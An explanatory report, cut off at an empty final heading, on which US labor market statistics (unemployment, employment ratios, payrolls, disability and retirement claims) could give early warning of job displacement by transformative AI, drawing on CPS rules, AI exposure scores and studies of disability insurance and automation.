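# Which labor market statistics would give early warning of job displacement by transformative AI

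## What happens in the official statistics when someone loses a job?

Labor market statistics are regular measures of how many people are working or looking for work, and of job openings, hires, layoffs and pay. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an agency of the Department of Labor, publishes the best-known ones, including the unemployment rate, which gets the most news coverage. Governments and central banks use these figures mainly to tell recessions from recoveries. More recently, economists have also begun to search them for signs that employers are replacing people with artificial intelligence.

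Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The case that matters for jobs is AI that can do a large share of paid work for less than a person costs. If employers adopted it quickly, governments would want to know before many people had spent years out of work. The unemployment rate may be a poor guide to these job losses, because it counts people without jobs only if they are looking for one.

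### Three states and three ratios

The rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), for which the Census Bureau interviews a sample of about 60,000 households each month. Records of unemployment benefits would not do instead, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, because they relate only to people who have applied for benefits. The interviewers ask about one particular week, normally the one containing the 12th of the month. From the answers the bureau places every civilian aged 16 or over, apart from people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, in one of three states. The rules appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*:

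- **Employed** people did at least one hour of paid work that week, as an employee or in their own business, or at least 15 hours unpaid in a family business. People temporarily away from a job, for instance on holiday or on strike, also count.
- **Unemployed** people had no work that week, were available for it, and took at least one active step to find a job in the four weeks ending with that week. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them need not search.
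- Everyone else is **outside the labor force**.

A person without a job generally counts as unemployed only if she has actively looked for work. An active search means taking steps that could lead directly to a job offer, such as sending an application, calling an employer or asking friends for leads. Reading job advertisements and taking a training course do not qualify. A bookkeeper who loses her job, enrolls in a retraining program and browses job listings is therefore counted as outside the labor force, the same category as a retiree. If she does one hour of paid freelance work in the survey week, she is counted as employed. Receiving unemployment benefits does not change either classification.

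Three ratios follow from the three states. The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed, and:

- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labor force × 100
- participation rate = labor force ÷ population × 100
- employment-population ratio = employed ÷ population × 100

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that in October 2026, out of a population of 275.7 million, 163.6 million people were employed, 7.1 million were unemployed and 105.0 million were outside the labor force. The unemployment rate was 4.1%, the participation rate 61.9% and the employment-population ratio 59.3%. About 6.0 million of the people outside the labor force said they wanted a job, and the bureau's broader measures of unemployment include some of them.

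Now take 1,000 adults, of whom 770 work, 30 search and 200 do neither, and let 20 of the workers lose their jobs.

| | Before | All 20 search | All 20 stop looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 770 | 750 | 750 |
| Unemployed | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Outside the labor force | 200 | 200 | 220 |
| Unemployment rate | 3.75% | 6.25% | 3.85% |
| Participation rate | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Employment-population ratio | 77% | 75% | 75% |

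Twenty people lose their jobs in each of the last two columns, but the unemployment rate rises by 2.5 points if they all look for work and by only 0.1 points if none of them do. The rate rises in the second case because the number of searchers stays at 30 while the labor force shrinks from 800 to 780. If a share *s* of the 20 look for work, the rate is (30 + 20*s*) ÷ (780 + 20*s*), which is 5.1% when half of them do. The rate can also fall. If none of the 20 look for work and five of the original 30 searchers stop looking, unemployment is 25 out of 775, or 3.2%, which is lower than before anyone lost a job. On the scale of the US population, 20 adults in 1,000 would be about 5.5 million people.

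The employment-population ratio falls to 75% whether or not the 20 look for new work, which makes it especially useful here. But it also drifts down as a population ages and more people retire, so economists often prefer the prime-age version, which covers ages 25 to 54. The ratio also doesn't change when someone swaps a salary for a few hours of casual work, because the one-hour rule still counts that person as employed.

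### Displacement, changed tasks and early warning

Displacement means that a job is lost, or never offered, because the employer no longer needs a person for the work. A change in the work alone does not count. Economists commonly treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and AI can take over some of those tasks while the job survives. For example, an insurer might have six claims handlers who spend a third of their time drafting letters, until an AI system takes over the drafting. The insurer might keep all six and settle more claims, in which case their tasks change but nobody's labor force state does. Or it might cut two of the jobs, which would be displacement.

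Even then, there may be no layoff to count. If two of the six leave voluntarily and the insurer does not replace them, the displaced people are the two applicants it would otherwise have hired. The CPS will classify each of them as unemployed, outside the labor force (perhaps because they stayed in college) or employed in another job, depending on what they do instead.

An early warning is a signal that arrives while there is still time to act. Its lead time runs from when the signal becomes usable to when displacement becomes entrenched, or hard to reverse, because workers or places have been without work for so long that they do not recover when demand returns. Confirmation means establishing afterwards, with fuller data, that the losses were real and that AI caused them. A statistic that is excellent for confirmation can still be useless as a warning, and quick signals tend to bring more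 false alarms.

### AI exposure scores

None of the three labor force states shows why someone lost a job. To link job losses to AI, researchers usually compare occupations with high and low AI exposure scores, which measure the extent to which an occupation's tasks could be done, or are being done, with AI.

Theoretical scores rate what AI could do. For the most influential one, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) used a rubric to judge whether AI is applicable to each task in an occupation. Other scores are based on observed use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, matches anonymized Claude conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks and publishes each occupation's share of the conversations. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined the two approaches by weighting the rubric ratings with those shares.

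The choice of score can decide the result. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, rebuilt the combined score ten times, drawing the conversation shares from different releases of Claude's consumer and enterprise data and from Microsoft's Copilot. They kept everything else the same, including the rubric, the statistical model and the 13.1 million survey records for 2015 to 2024. The estimated effect of exposure on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from consumer to enterprise conversations reversed its sign at every release. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data and 0.22 points using the latest.

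Occupation scores based on AI usage are skewed by who uses the product. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but only 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut corrected for this by dividing each occupation's score by the ratio of its conversation share to its employment share. The estimate based on Claude data then shrank by 93% and became statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the Copilot estimate shrank by 42% and remained significant. They treat the raw and corrected estimates as bounds on the true effect. These bounds are valid only if the tasks people bring to AI within an occupation are skewed in the same direction as the mix of occupations, which cannot be checked with current data.

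Conversation logs cover people who work with AI, so a worker whom AI has replaced drops out of them. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage scores pick up augmentation (AI helping people who still have their jobs) more directly than substitution. Theoretical scores avoid that fault, but they also mark jobs that employers never automate. A finding that holds under both kinds of score seems more trustworthy than one that holds under only one.

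### The readings for November 2026

The bureau published its November figures on December 4, 2026. Payrolls fell by 6,000, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate nevertheless fell to 4.0%. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) gives the unrounded rate as 4.03% and the prime-age employment-population ratio as 80.7%, the same as in October. The unemployment rate was 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026).

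Four in five prime-age adults are in work, so mass displacement is unlikely to have happened already. Losses in particular occupations might still not show up in this average, which also excludes everyone under 25, including most people looking for a first job.

Analysts disagreed about the month's report. The labor force had shrunk by 178,000, and Gould's *A weakening labor market* argues that unemployment fell for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics, who called the same report "awesomely strong" because an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire. One month's data cannot settle the disagreement, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics regards a monthly change in employment as statistically significant only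 if it is at least about 122,000 in the payroll survey or about 650,000 in the household survey. The loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore not statistically significant, and the fall of 178,000 in the labor force may well not be either.

Berger shows that the one-million drop in the labor force over the year, reported by Rainey among others, is probably an artifact. If real, it would suggest the kind of mass withdrawal that the unemployment rate would miss. But each January the bureau brings new population estimates into the CPS without revising the earlier months, so a comparison across January mixes real change with a break in the series. In an experimental version that removes the break, the labor force grew by 337,000, still a marked slowdown from the year before, when it grew by more than a million.

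### How payrolls and unemployment can fall together

The two numbers differ partly because they come from different surveys. The payroll figure comes from the records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. It counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice, and it omits groups such as the unincorporated self-employed. The two surveys can also diverge by chance in any single month.

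Employment and the unemployment rate can both fall without anyone being displaced. Suppose eight of the 770 workers in the earlier example of 1,000 adults emigrate, and employers fill six of the vacant posts from among the 30 searchers and leave two empty. Employment falls by two, to 768, and the unemployment rate falls from 3.75% to 3.0% (24 out of 792). The employment-population ratio rises from 77.0% to 77.4%, because the emigrants have left the population as well. If the eight had retired instead, payrolls and unemployment would be the same, but the ratio would have fallen to 76.8%, which is another reason to look at prime-age adults.

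Economists use a benchmark called breakeven employment growth, the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep unemployment steady. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) derives it from a trend level of payrolls:

trend payrolls = working-age population × trend participation rate × (1 − natural unemployment rate) × survey adjustment

The natural rate is the unemployment rate that would remain if the economy fully used its resources. The adjustment reconciles the payroll and household surveys. Breakeven growth is the monthly change in this trend level, so it is small when the population barely grows.

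The United States is roughly in this situation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) puts net migration below zero in 2025 and between −890,000 and −340,000 in 2026. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, estimate that breakeven growth fell from a peak of about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 to about −3,000 between August and December 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* gives a range of 15,000 to 87,000 for 2026. Actual job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), considers that fast enough by most estimates to stop unemployment from rising. With a breakeven near zero, Murray and Vidangos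 of the Federal Reserve Board expected payrolls to be almost as likely to fall as to rise in any month, according to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026). They thought one or more months of 2026 could bring losses as large as 100,000.

So a negative payroll number is a much less useful warning than it used to be. The benchmark that replaces it, the monthly job growth needed to keep unemployment steady (the "breakeven"), is also uncertain. The Chicago Fed found that during the immigration surge of 2022 to 2024, using different population estimates changed the breakeven by up to 66,000 jobs a month.

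Participation is the harder input to handle when watching for job displacement by AI. Cheremukhin and colleagues calculate that with constant participation, the breakeven at the end of 2025 would have been about 30,000 jobs a month, well above their main estimate. Their benchmark uses a rolling average of actual participation, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to tell in real time how much of the decline in participation reflects economic conditions. If AI slowly pushed people out of work and they did not search for new jobs, participation would fall, the breakeven would fall with it, and weak payroll growth would look normal. By the formula above, a decline in participation of a tenth of a percentage point over a year, equivalent to more than a quarter of a million people, lowers the breakeven by roughly 20,000 jobs a month.

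## How much job loss has disability insurance hidden?

Disability insurance is one of the best-studied ways that people who lost their jobs have left the labor force without being counted as unemployed. The main US program, Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), pays a monthly benefit to workers whose health keeps them from working. Someone who loses a job and applies for SSDI has usually stopped looking for work, so she goes straight from employed to outside the labor force. One well-known estimate is that by the late 1990s, such moves were lowering the US unemployment rate by about half a percentage point.

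### Who qualifies, and for how much

Autor and Duggan (2006) describe the entry conditions in *The Growth in the Social Security Disability Rolls*. An applicant must have worked in at least five of the last ten years (younger workers need less). She must also have a physical or mental impairment that will last at least a year or end in death, and that prevents "substantial gainful activity", which in practice means earning more than a monthly limit ($860 in 2006, $1,690 in 2026). Cash benefits start only after five full months of disability, and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, after two years on the program. An applicant who takes a decent job in the meantime loses her claim, so people who expect to find one have less reason to apply.

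The decision itself depends on more than health. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2018), in *The Effect of Economic Conditions on the Disability Insurance Program*, set out its five steps:

1. A Social Security office checks the applicant's work record and current earnings.
2. A state examiner rejects impairments that are minor or temporary.
3. The examiner approves anyone whose condition is on, or as severe as those on, an official list of more than 100 severe impairments.
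4. The examiner rejects those who could still do one of their past jobs.
5. For everyone left, the examiner asks whether the person could do any job in the national economy, given her age, education and work history. It does not matter whether such jobs exist where she lives.

Age and schooling can therefore decide whether someone gets benefits. A 57-year-old warehouse worker with a bad back and no high school diploma may qualify when a 35-year-old graduate with the same back problem would not. Autor and Duggan compare the resulting program to long-term unemployment insurance for people no employer will hire.

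The benefit formula also replaces a larger share of earnings for low-paid workers. It uses a worker's average monthly earnings over her career, adjusted for general wage growth. The benefit is 90% of earnings up to a first threshold, 32% of earnings between that and a second threshold, and 15% of earnings above it. With thresholds of $1,200 and $7,400, which are close to recent values, someone who averaged $2,000 a month would get $1,336, or 67% of her earnings, and someone who averaged $10,000 would get $3,454, or 35%.

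The thresholds rise with average wages, so the program became more generous to workers whose pay grew more slowly than average. In *The Rise in Disability Recipiency and the Decline in Unemployment*, an early draft of the half-point study, Autor and Duggan (2001) calculate that benefits could replace 53% of pay in 1979 and 63% in 1998 for a man in his early fifties at the 10th percentile of earnings. The replacement rate did not rise at the 90th percentile.

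Few people leave disability insurance for work. In 2004 only about 7% of recipients left, and most of them had died or reached retirement age. A worker who enters the program during a slump is therefore unlikely to return to work when employers start hiring again.

### The half-point estimate

In the late 1970s and early 1980s the government tightened the program sharply. Between 1980 and 1983 it ended the benefits of more than 380,000 people, and after a public backlash Congress loosened the rules in 1984. The new rules required examiners to give weight to pain, assess mental illness less strictly, consider the combined effect of several minor ailments, and defer to the applicant's own doctor. The share of initial awards based on medical criteria alone fell from 82% just before the reform to 58% in 2000. The share of adults aged 25 to 64 receiving benefits rose from 2.2% in 1985 to 4.1%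 in 2005.

Autor and Duggan (2003), in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*, asked what this did to people who lost their jobs. Their theory concerns "conditional applicants", workers with health problems who would not quit a job to seek benefits but would apply if they lost it. A more generous program enlarges this group, but the effect appears only when employers cut back.

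To test the theory, they needed job losses unrelated to workers' health or willingness to work. They predicted each state's employment from its mix of industries at the start of a period and the growth of those industries in the rest of the country. If the steel industry was shrinking nationally, for example, a state with many steelworkers should have lost more jobs than a state with none, regardless of its residents' health or willingness to work. The method fails if national industry trends are related to changes in the supply of workers in particular states.

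Disability insurance applications became much more sensitive to falls in employment. Between 1978 and 1984, a predicted 1% fall in a state's employment brought 1.3 extra applications per 1,000 adults under 65. After 1984 the response was about three times as large, though it grew less when measured over three-year intervals.

The change was just as marked among high school dropouts, the group most likely to receive benefits. In the earlier period, when their employment fell by one percentage point, nonparticipation rose by 0.46 points and unemployment by 0.54. After 1984, nonparticipation rose by essentially the full point. The claim that displaced dropouts became twice as likely to leave the labor force is based on this comparison. A model that pools all the years gives a smaller rise, from 0.57 to 0.91 points.

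These are net figures over three-year windows. They do not imply that every dropout who lost a job stopped looking for work, because they leave out those who found another job within the window. Some of the effect also comes from people who were already outside the labor force and returned more slowly.

From the pooled rise of 0.34, Autor and Duggan worked out how much unemployment the program had hidden. The typical dropout in 1984 worked in an industry whose share of national employment fell by 8.53% over the next 14 years. Multiplying the two gives 2.9% of dropouts who would have been unemployed in 1998 under the old rules. Dropouts made up 12.1% of adults aged 25 to 64, and about four-fifths of that age group was in the labor force, so:

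hidden unemployment = 8.53 × 0.34 × 0.121 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.44 percentage points

The measured unemployment rate for this age group was 3.4%, so the hidden unemployment was more than an eighth of the measured amount.

The 2001 draft put the figure at 0.65 points. Both versions take dropouts to be about 12% of the population, so the difference most likely comes from the estimated shock or the estimated change in behavior. A modest change in either would be enough to explain it. Raising 0.34 by one standard error, to 0.50, increases the result from 0.44 to 0.65 points, and lowering it by the same amount reduces the result to 0.23. The half-point figure is therefore a rough estimate, and the true value is probably a few tenths of a point.

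It is less certain that the disability program caused all of it. As a check, Autor and Duggan converted the extra applications into a rise in labor force exit among dropouts and got between 0.15 and 0.50, a range that includes their 0.34. But the conversion assumes that every extra applicant would otherwise have stayed in the labor force. They acknowledge in the draft that the estimate is too high if anything else made dropouts quicker to leave the labor force, and possibly too low because it leaves out everyone with a diploma.

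Michaud and Wiczer (2018), in *The Disability Option*, reached a compatible result with a different method, a model in which workers face both health and wage risks. In their model, falling wages at the bottom of the distribution raised disability awards by 27% in the 1980s and 1990s, and population aging mattered more after that.

For early warning, the speed of the process matters as much as its size. A change of 0.44 points over 14 years averages about 0.03 points a year, far too little to notice in monthly figures. Autor and Duggan published their result almost two decades after the reform.

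### Coal towns and the Great Recession

Coal mining offers a cleaner test because conditions in coal towns have little effect on the price of coal. Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders (2002) followed disability payments in Appalachia through the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. A 10% drop in local earnings raised SSDI payments by 3% to 4%, and payments fell when earnings rose. Lasting changes in earnings had a much stronger effect than temporary ones. This matters for AI because an employer who has automated a job is unlikely to bring it back when the economy recovers. Maestas and colleagues report that a later study of oil and gas regions found a similar response, but they caution that neither result can be applied to the whole country. Mining and drilling are also hard on the body, so these regions probably had more workers than most with a plausible medical claim.

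For a national estimate, Maestas and colleagues used the Great Recession, which began in December 2007. They took all 10.2 million SSDI applications filed between October 2006 and December 2012 that reached medical review, and followed appeals until 2016. They compared the number of applications with the number of unemployed people in each state and month. This comparison separates the effect of the recession from national trends such as the aging of the baby boomers.

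The recession led 1.4 million people to apply for disability insurance between 2008 and 2012. Just over a quarter of them would have applied anyway but did so a few months sooner. The other million or so would not otherwise have applied. More than 400,000 of these extra applicants got benefits, making up 8.9% of all new recipients in those years. Only 9% of the extra applicants had an impairment severe enough to qualify automatically. Another 33% qualified because they had limited capacity to work and no transferable skills, and 58% were turned down.

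The US labor force was 154 million people at the time, so the extra awards equaled about 0.3% of it, and all the extra applications about 0.6%. Meanwhile, the unemployment rate rose from 5% to 10%. In a sudden slump, disability insurance hid only a small part of the job loss, and the unemployment rate gave a clear signal. The slow decline of the industries that employed dropouts was harder to see because it produced no comparable jump in unemployment.

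Maestas and colleagues measure the downturn by the number of unemployed people, so their measure leaves out anyone who lost a job and never looked for another. They acknowledge this limitation and explain that no better monthly series existed for states. If AI pushed people directly out of the labor force, the relationship they estimated might not hold.

*Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance in the Great Recession* (Mueller, Rothstein and von Wachter, 2016) found no evidence that job losers turn to disability insurance when their unemployment benefits run out. Unemployment benefits normally last up to 26 weeks, but in 2009 Congress extended them to as many as 99 weeks in some states. People laid off at about the same time therefore ran out of benefits at very different dates, depending on where they lived. If running out of benefits led people to apply for SSDI, applications should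 have risen after those dates.

They found no sign in the actual data that longer unemployment benefits reduced SSDI applications, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect of meaningful size. Their model had allowed for a large effect. In an illustrative version, 83% of SSDI applicants search for work until their unemployment benefits end and only then apply, and another 26 weeks of benefits would cut applications by more than a quarter.

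A second piece of evidence suggests that this is because SSDI and unemployment insurance mostly serve different people. Using data on CPS respondents interviewed a year apart, Mueller and colleagues found that only 28% of new SSDI recipients had worked or looked for work in the previous calendar year, and only 4% of that group had received unemployment benefits.

This is consistent with the million extra applications, because Maestas and colleagues count everyone whom the recession led to apply, while Mueller and colleagues test only whether people apply when their unemployment benefits run out. Some people may apply as soon as they lose a job, and others may never have qualified for unemployment benefits. Still others were already out of work and might have found a job in better times. So a wave of workers exhausting their unemployment benefits does not reliably predict a rise in disability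 claims, and a lack of claims does not mean those workers found jobs.

### European evidence

Disability programs in Europe have often been larger than those in the United States. Around 2000, 4.5% of Americans aged 20 to 64 received disability benefits, compared with an average of 6.5% in other industrialized countries, according to figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that Autor and Duggan cite.

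Britain's former coalfields are the best-known example of hidden job loss. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University found that recorded unemployment among men there rose surprisingly little after the pits closed in the 1980s, mainly because men left the labor force, many of them for sickness and disability benefits. They later estimated the hidden unemployment by comparing benefit claim rates in depressed areas with those in the most prosperous parts of the country, after allowing for differences in underlying health. The method does not assume that claimants were faking illness, since a former miner with lung disease might still have had a job in a stronger local economy.

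In the Netherlands, the rules made disability insurance an accepted way to reduce staff. Until 1987, assessors could consider a person's poor chances of finding work when deciding how disabled they were. Employers and unions had reason to prefer disability insurance to layoffs, because its benefits were more generous and lasted longer than unemployment pay. From the late 1990s, the government tightened the assessments and made employers bear more of the cost of sick pay and disability claims. New claims fell by more than half, but this fall was not a sign of a stronger labor market.

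Norway's population registers link individuals to their employers and benefits, so researchers there can study individual workers instead of inferring their behavior from regional totals. Mari Rege, Kjetil Telle and Mark Votruba (2009) compared workers whose plants had shrunk with similar workers whose plants had not, and found that downsizing increased disability claims. This is stronger causal evidence than the US state comparisons because it concerns the affected workers themselves. But Norway's benefits are more generous and easier to get than America's, so the effect may be a different size in the US.

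### Disability applications as a warning

Disability insurance applications have some advantages as an indicator. Social Security publishes them monthly for every state, and they have no sampling error because they count actual filings. They can also respond quickly, since Maestas and colleagues found that most of the effect of unemployment on applications came in the same month.

Awards are much slower to respond. More than half of the extra awards during the Great Recession came on appeal, and cases that reached a hearing took almost three years on average from the first filing. By the time awards rise, many applicants have been out of work for years.

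The greater difficulty is that applications rise little when unemployment rises. A one-point increase in the unemployment rate, or about 1.5 million more people out of work, added about 4,600 applications a month to an average of 136,000, an increase of 3.4%. If AI displaced 150,000 people and they applied at the same rate, national applications would rise by about 460 a month, or 0.3%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation. Local or occupational concentrations might be easier to see, but the published state counts do not show applicants' previous jobs.

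Changes in policy and administration also affect disability numbers, sometimes pushing them down when job losses rise. In 2020 the United States had its steepest job losses since the Depression, yet disability applications fell, partly because Social Security had closed its offices to most visitors. Applications had already been declining since 2010, when they peaked at about 2.9 million on Social Security's broader count. By the early 2020s they were below 2 million a year. The number of disabled workers on the rolls fell from almost 9 million in 2014 to a little over 7 million in 2024. A strong labor market explains some of the decline, but so do stricter decisions by appeal judges after 2011 and the movement of baby boomers from disability to retirement benefits.

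In June 2024 Social Security changed the rules again, cutting the period over which it considers an applicant's past jobs from 15 years to five. An examiner can no longer reject a van driver with a back injury on the ground that she could still do the bookkeeping job she held ten years earlier. Such a change can raise the number of awards, and may encourage applications, even if employers' demand for workers stays the same.

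So disability applications could rise without job displacement, or stay flat despite it. Disability claims seem more useful for confirmation. Once another statistic has shown that employment is falling in a place or age group, they can help explain where people went.

### Would office workers apply?

The people most exposed to AI differ from those in the studies above. Many have degrees and desk jobs, and fewer of them would probably claim disability insurance.

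The benefit formula replaces a smaller share of their pay, and the decision rules count against them. Applicants can be rejected at the last step because of their education and transferable skills, and many people with physical impairments can still do a desk job. In the late 1990s, high school dropouts aged 40 to 54 were more than four times as likely to receive federal disability benefits as people of the same age who had finished high school. The most direct evidence comes from Autor and Duggan's 2001 draft, which examined how labor force participation changed when the program tightened and then loosened. Participation among male dropouts responded strongly, and the draft reports no similar relationship for any other education group.

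That evidence comes from a period when educated workers could find other jobs. If AI removed much of the demand for office work, a 58-year-old accountant with depression or chronic back pain might no longer have skills that transferred to other work. More than 60% of the extra applicants in the Great Recession had conditions that are difficult to verify, mostly musculoskeletal and mental, which office workers also have.

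Even then, the rules might not reflect her situation for some time. Social Security has long used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalog of jobs last revised in 1991, to judge what work an applicant could do. An examiner using an outdated catalog could reject someone for being able to do a job that AI has largely eliminated.

Disability records would include almost no one from two groups. Graduates who never get a first job lack the work history to qualify, even if they are in poor health. Most workers can claim Social Security retirement benefits instead from age 62, without medical evidence.

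## How often does job loss turn into early retirement?

A worker who loses her job at 62 can leave the labor force more easily through Social Security retirement benefits than through disability insurance, because almost anyone who has worked for ten years can claim them. Claiming at 62 permanently lowers the monthly benefit. For people born in 1960 or later, it is 30% less than if they had claimed at 67.

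Some people retire earlier by other means. Some live on savings, though few have enough to do so for long. Coile and Levine (2015) report in *Recessions and Retirement* that in 2007 nearly six in ten households approaching retirement held less than $25,000 in stocks. An employer may offer a buyout, a payment to people who agree to resign or retire. In several European countries, long-lasting unemployment benefits have supported older workers until pension age.

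How workers enter early retirement affects whether the statistics record their job loss. Americans who draw unemployment benefits must normally look for work, so the CPS counts them as unemployed until they stop looking. Someone who takes a buyout and does not look for work never appears as unemployed, and her employer has no layoff to report.

### Recessions and retirement in the United States

Coile and Levine used 25 years of CPS data to test whether older workers retire sooner when jobs are scarce. They compared states where unemployment rose a lot with states where it rose less, after accounting for national trends and lasting differences between states. A five-point rise in the unemployment rate, about as large as that of the Great Recession, raised the yearly probability of retirement by about one percentage point, from an average of 13% to about 14%. The study measures the retirement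 rate of all older workers in a weak labor market, including those who kept their jobs, so it does not show what share of job losers retire.

Retirement rose with unemployment starting at age 61, just before Social Security becomes available. It did not between 55 and 60, presumably because few people that age can afford to stop working.

The effect was largest for high school graduates without a college degree. The same rise in unemployment increased their probability of retiring by 1.8 percentage points, or nearly 20%, while the estimates for other groups were positive but not statistically significant. Coile and Levine suggest that high school dropouts often retire early whatever the state of the economy, because of poor health and physically demanding work, and that more skilled workers seldom lose their jobs in a recession. If AI displaced office workers, job loss would no longer be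 rare among skilled workers, and college graduates might start to retire involuntarily too.

Graduates are also more likely to retire when stock returns are high. Among those aged 62 to 69, a rise of 77 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the ten-year stock return increased the retirement rate by 1.5 percentage points. So if AI raised share prices while displacing office workers, retirements among graduates could rise for both reasons, and we could not tell from the total how many people had lost their jobs.

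Early retirement is also hard to undo. Coile and Levine found that people who reached retirement age around a recession had lower incomes in their seventies, and that a recession in a person's late fifties shortened their life expectancy.

### When the benefit system opens an exit

How often job loss turns into early retirement depends a lot on the benefits available, as Austria shows. From 1988 to 1993, in regions where the steel industry was in trouble, the government let many workers aged 50 and over draw unemployment benefits for up to four years, instead of a year or less. Inderbitzin, Staubli and Zweimüller (2016), in *Extended Unemployment Benefits and Early Retirement*, found that the extension led more workers over 50 to leave work for good, going from unemployment benefits to disability benefits or a pension. It also led some workers over 55 to take unemployment benefits in place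 of the disability benefits they would otherwise have claimed.

The ages reflect the Austrian rules, which relaxed the test for disability benefits at 55. A 51-year-old could use four years of unemployment benefits to reach that age, while a 56-year-old could choose between the two programs immediately. Disability claims among people over 55 could therefore fall even as more older people left work. In an earlier version of the paper, Inderbitzin and colleagues (2013) concluded that the benefits were too generous.

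Closing a route into early retirement can also move people between categories. *Prolongation of Working Life* (2025) reports that disability applications among Dutch people over 60 doubled after the government abolished early retirement schemes and raised the pension age. Some of that increase probably came from people who would have retired under the old rules but were still working, and so could apply.

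### Workers whose employers automated

Firms cut jobs for many reasons in a recession. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) isolates automation using the accounts of 35,567 Dutch firms from 2000 to 2016. Dutch firms record what they pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The paper defines a spike as a year in which a firm's automation spending, relative to its other costs, was at least three times its usual level. It finds spikes at 10,422 firms and treats the largest one at each firm as its automation event.

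They then followed workers who had been with their employer for at least three years, and compared them with workers in the same sector who had similar past earnings but whose employers had their automation event at least five years later. Firms that automate tend to grow faster than firms that never do, so comparing early automators with late ones avoids a bias. The method still depends on nothing else having changed at the firm at the same time. The results held up when the researchers excluded firms with mergers or restructurings, and became somewhat smaller when they excluded firms that seemed to have new managers.

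Over five years, the average worker lost earnings equal to 10% of a year's pay, or about 4,000 euros. The published version, Bessen and colleagues (2025), puts the loss at 9% and finds larger losses among older and middle-educated workers. Time out of work explains most of it, since daily pay hardly changed for people who had a job. The 2020 draft breaks the outcomes down as follows:

| Outcome | Effect of automation on the average worker |
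|---|---|
| Days without work | 13 more over five years, including about 4.5 in the fifth |
| Unemployment, disability and welfare benefits | 600 euros more over five years, or 15% of the lost earnings |
| Early retirement | 0.3 percentage points more likely by the fifth year, against 1.7% in the comparison group |
| Self-employment | 0.3 percentage points more likely by the fifth year, against 5.2% in the comparison group |

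All the extra benefit money came from unemployment insurance, and disability payments fell slightly. If an extra 0.3% of workers were retired for the whole of the fifth year, early retirement would account for 1.1 days per worker, or about a quarter of the 4.5 extra days without work. These averages cover workers of all ages, most of whom kept their jobs, so the risk of early retirement for older displaced workers must have been much higher.

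The losses also built up slowly as workers left a few at a time, so statistics on mass layoffs would probably have missed them. By the fifth year, the workers' rate of leaving was 12.5%, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Dutch unemployment benefits lasted up to 38 months at the time, so American workers in the same position might have returned to work sooner or left the labor force with less support.

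German evidence suggests that early retirement can hide automation's harm to workers. Earlier research had found no sign that industrial robots caused German manufacturing workers to lose jobs or earnings. In *Training or Retiring?*, Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues (2025) counted people in the same regions who left work for good after turning 50 but before the legal retirement age. Between 1994 and 2014, the share of manufacturing workers who retired early was 0.41 percentage points higher in regions with high robot exposure than in regions with low exposure, or about 2.5% higher in relative terms. The effect is small, and some of the robot estimates lose statistical significance when the margin of error is calculated more strictly.

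Most of the workers who retired because of robots did so without first becoming unemployed. Workers in regions hit by import competition more often used unemployment benefits as a bridge to a pension. Across all causes, 72% of early retirements in the German data involved no unemployment, so an unemployment rate would have missed most of them.

The first results for AI in the United States look different. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, used CPS interviews a year apart to see which workers aged 55 and over had stopped working. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, older workers in occupations exposed to AI were less likely to stop than others. That difference has since almost disappeared. Compared with the earlier pattern, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure is now associated with an extra 0.50 percentage points in the share who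 stop working. For computer programmers, the model implies that the share who stop working within a year has risen from 8.7% to 11.1%.

Unemployment rose by 0.28 points and self-described retirement by only 0.02, so the unemployment rate seems to capture at least part of the change so far. But some of the unemployed may retire after failing to find work, and a year may be too short to see this. The comparison also cannot rule out other causes that affected the same occupations after 2022, and Sanzenbacher mentions federal research cuts as one possibility.

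### The COVID-19 retirements

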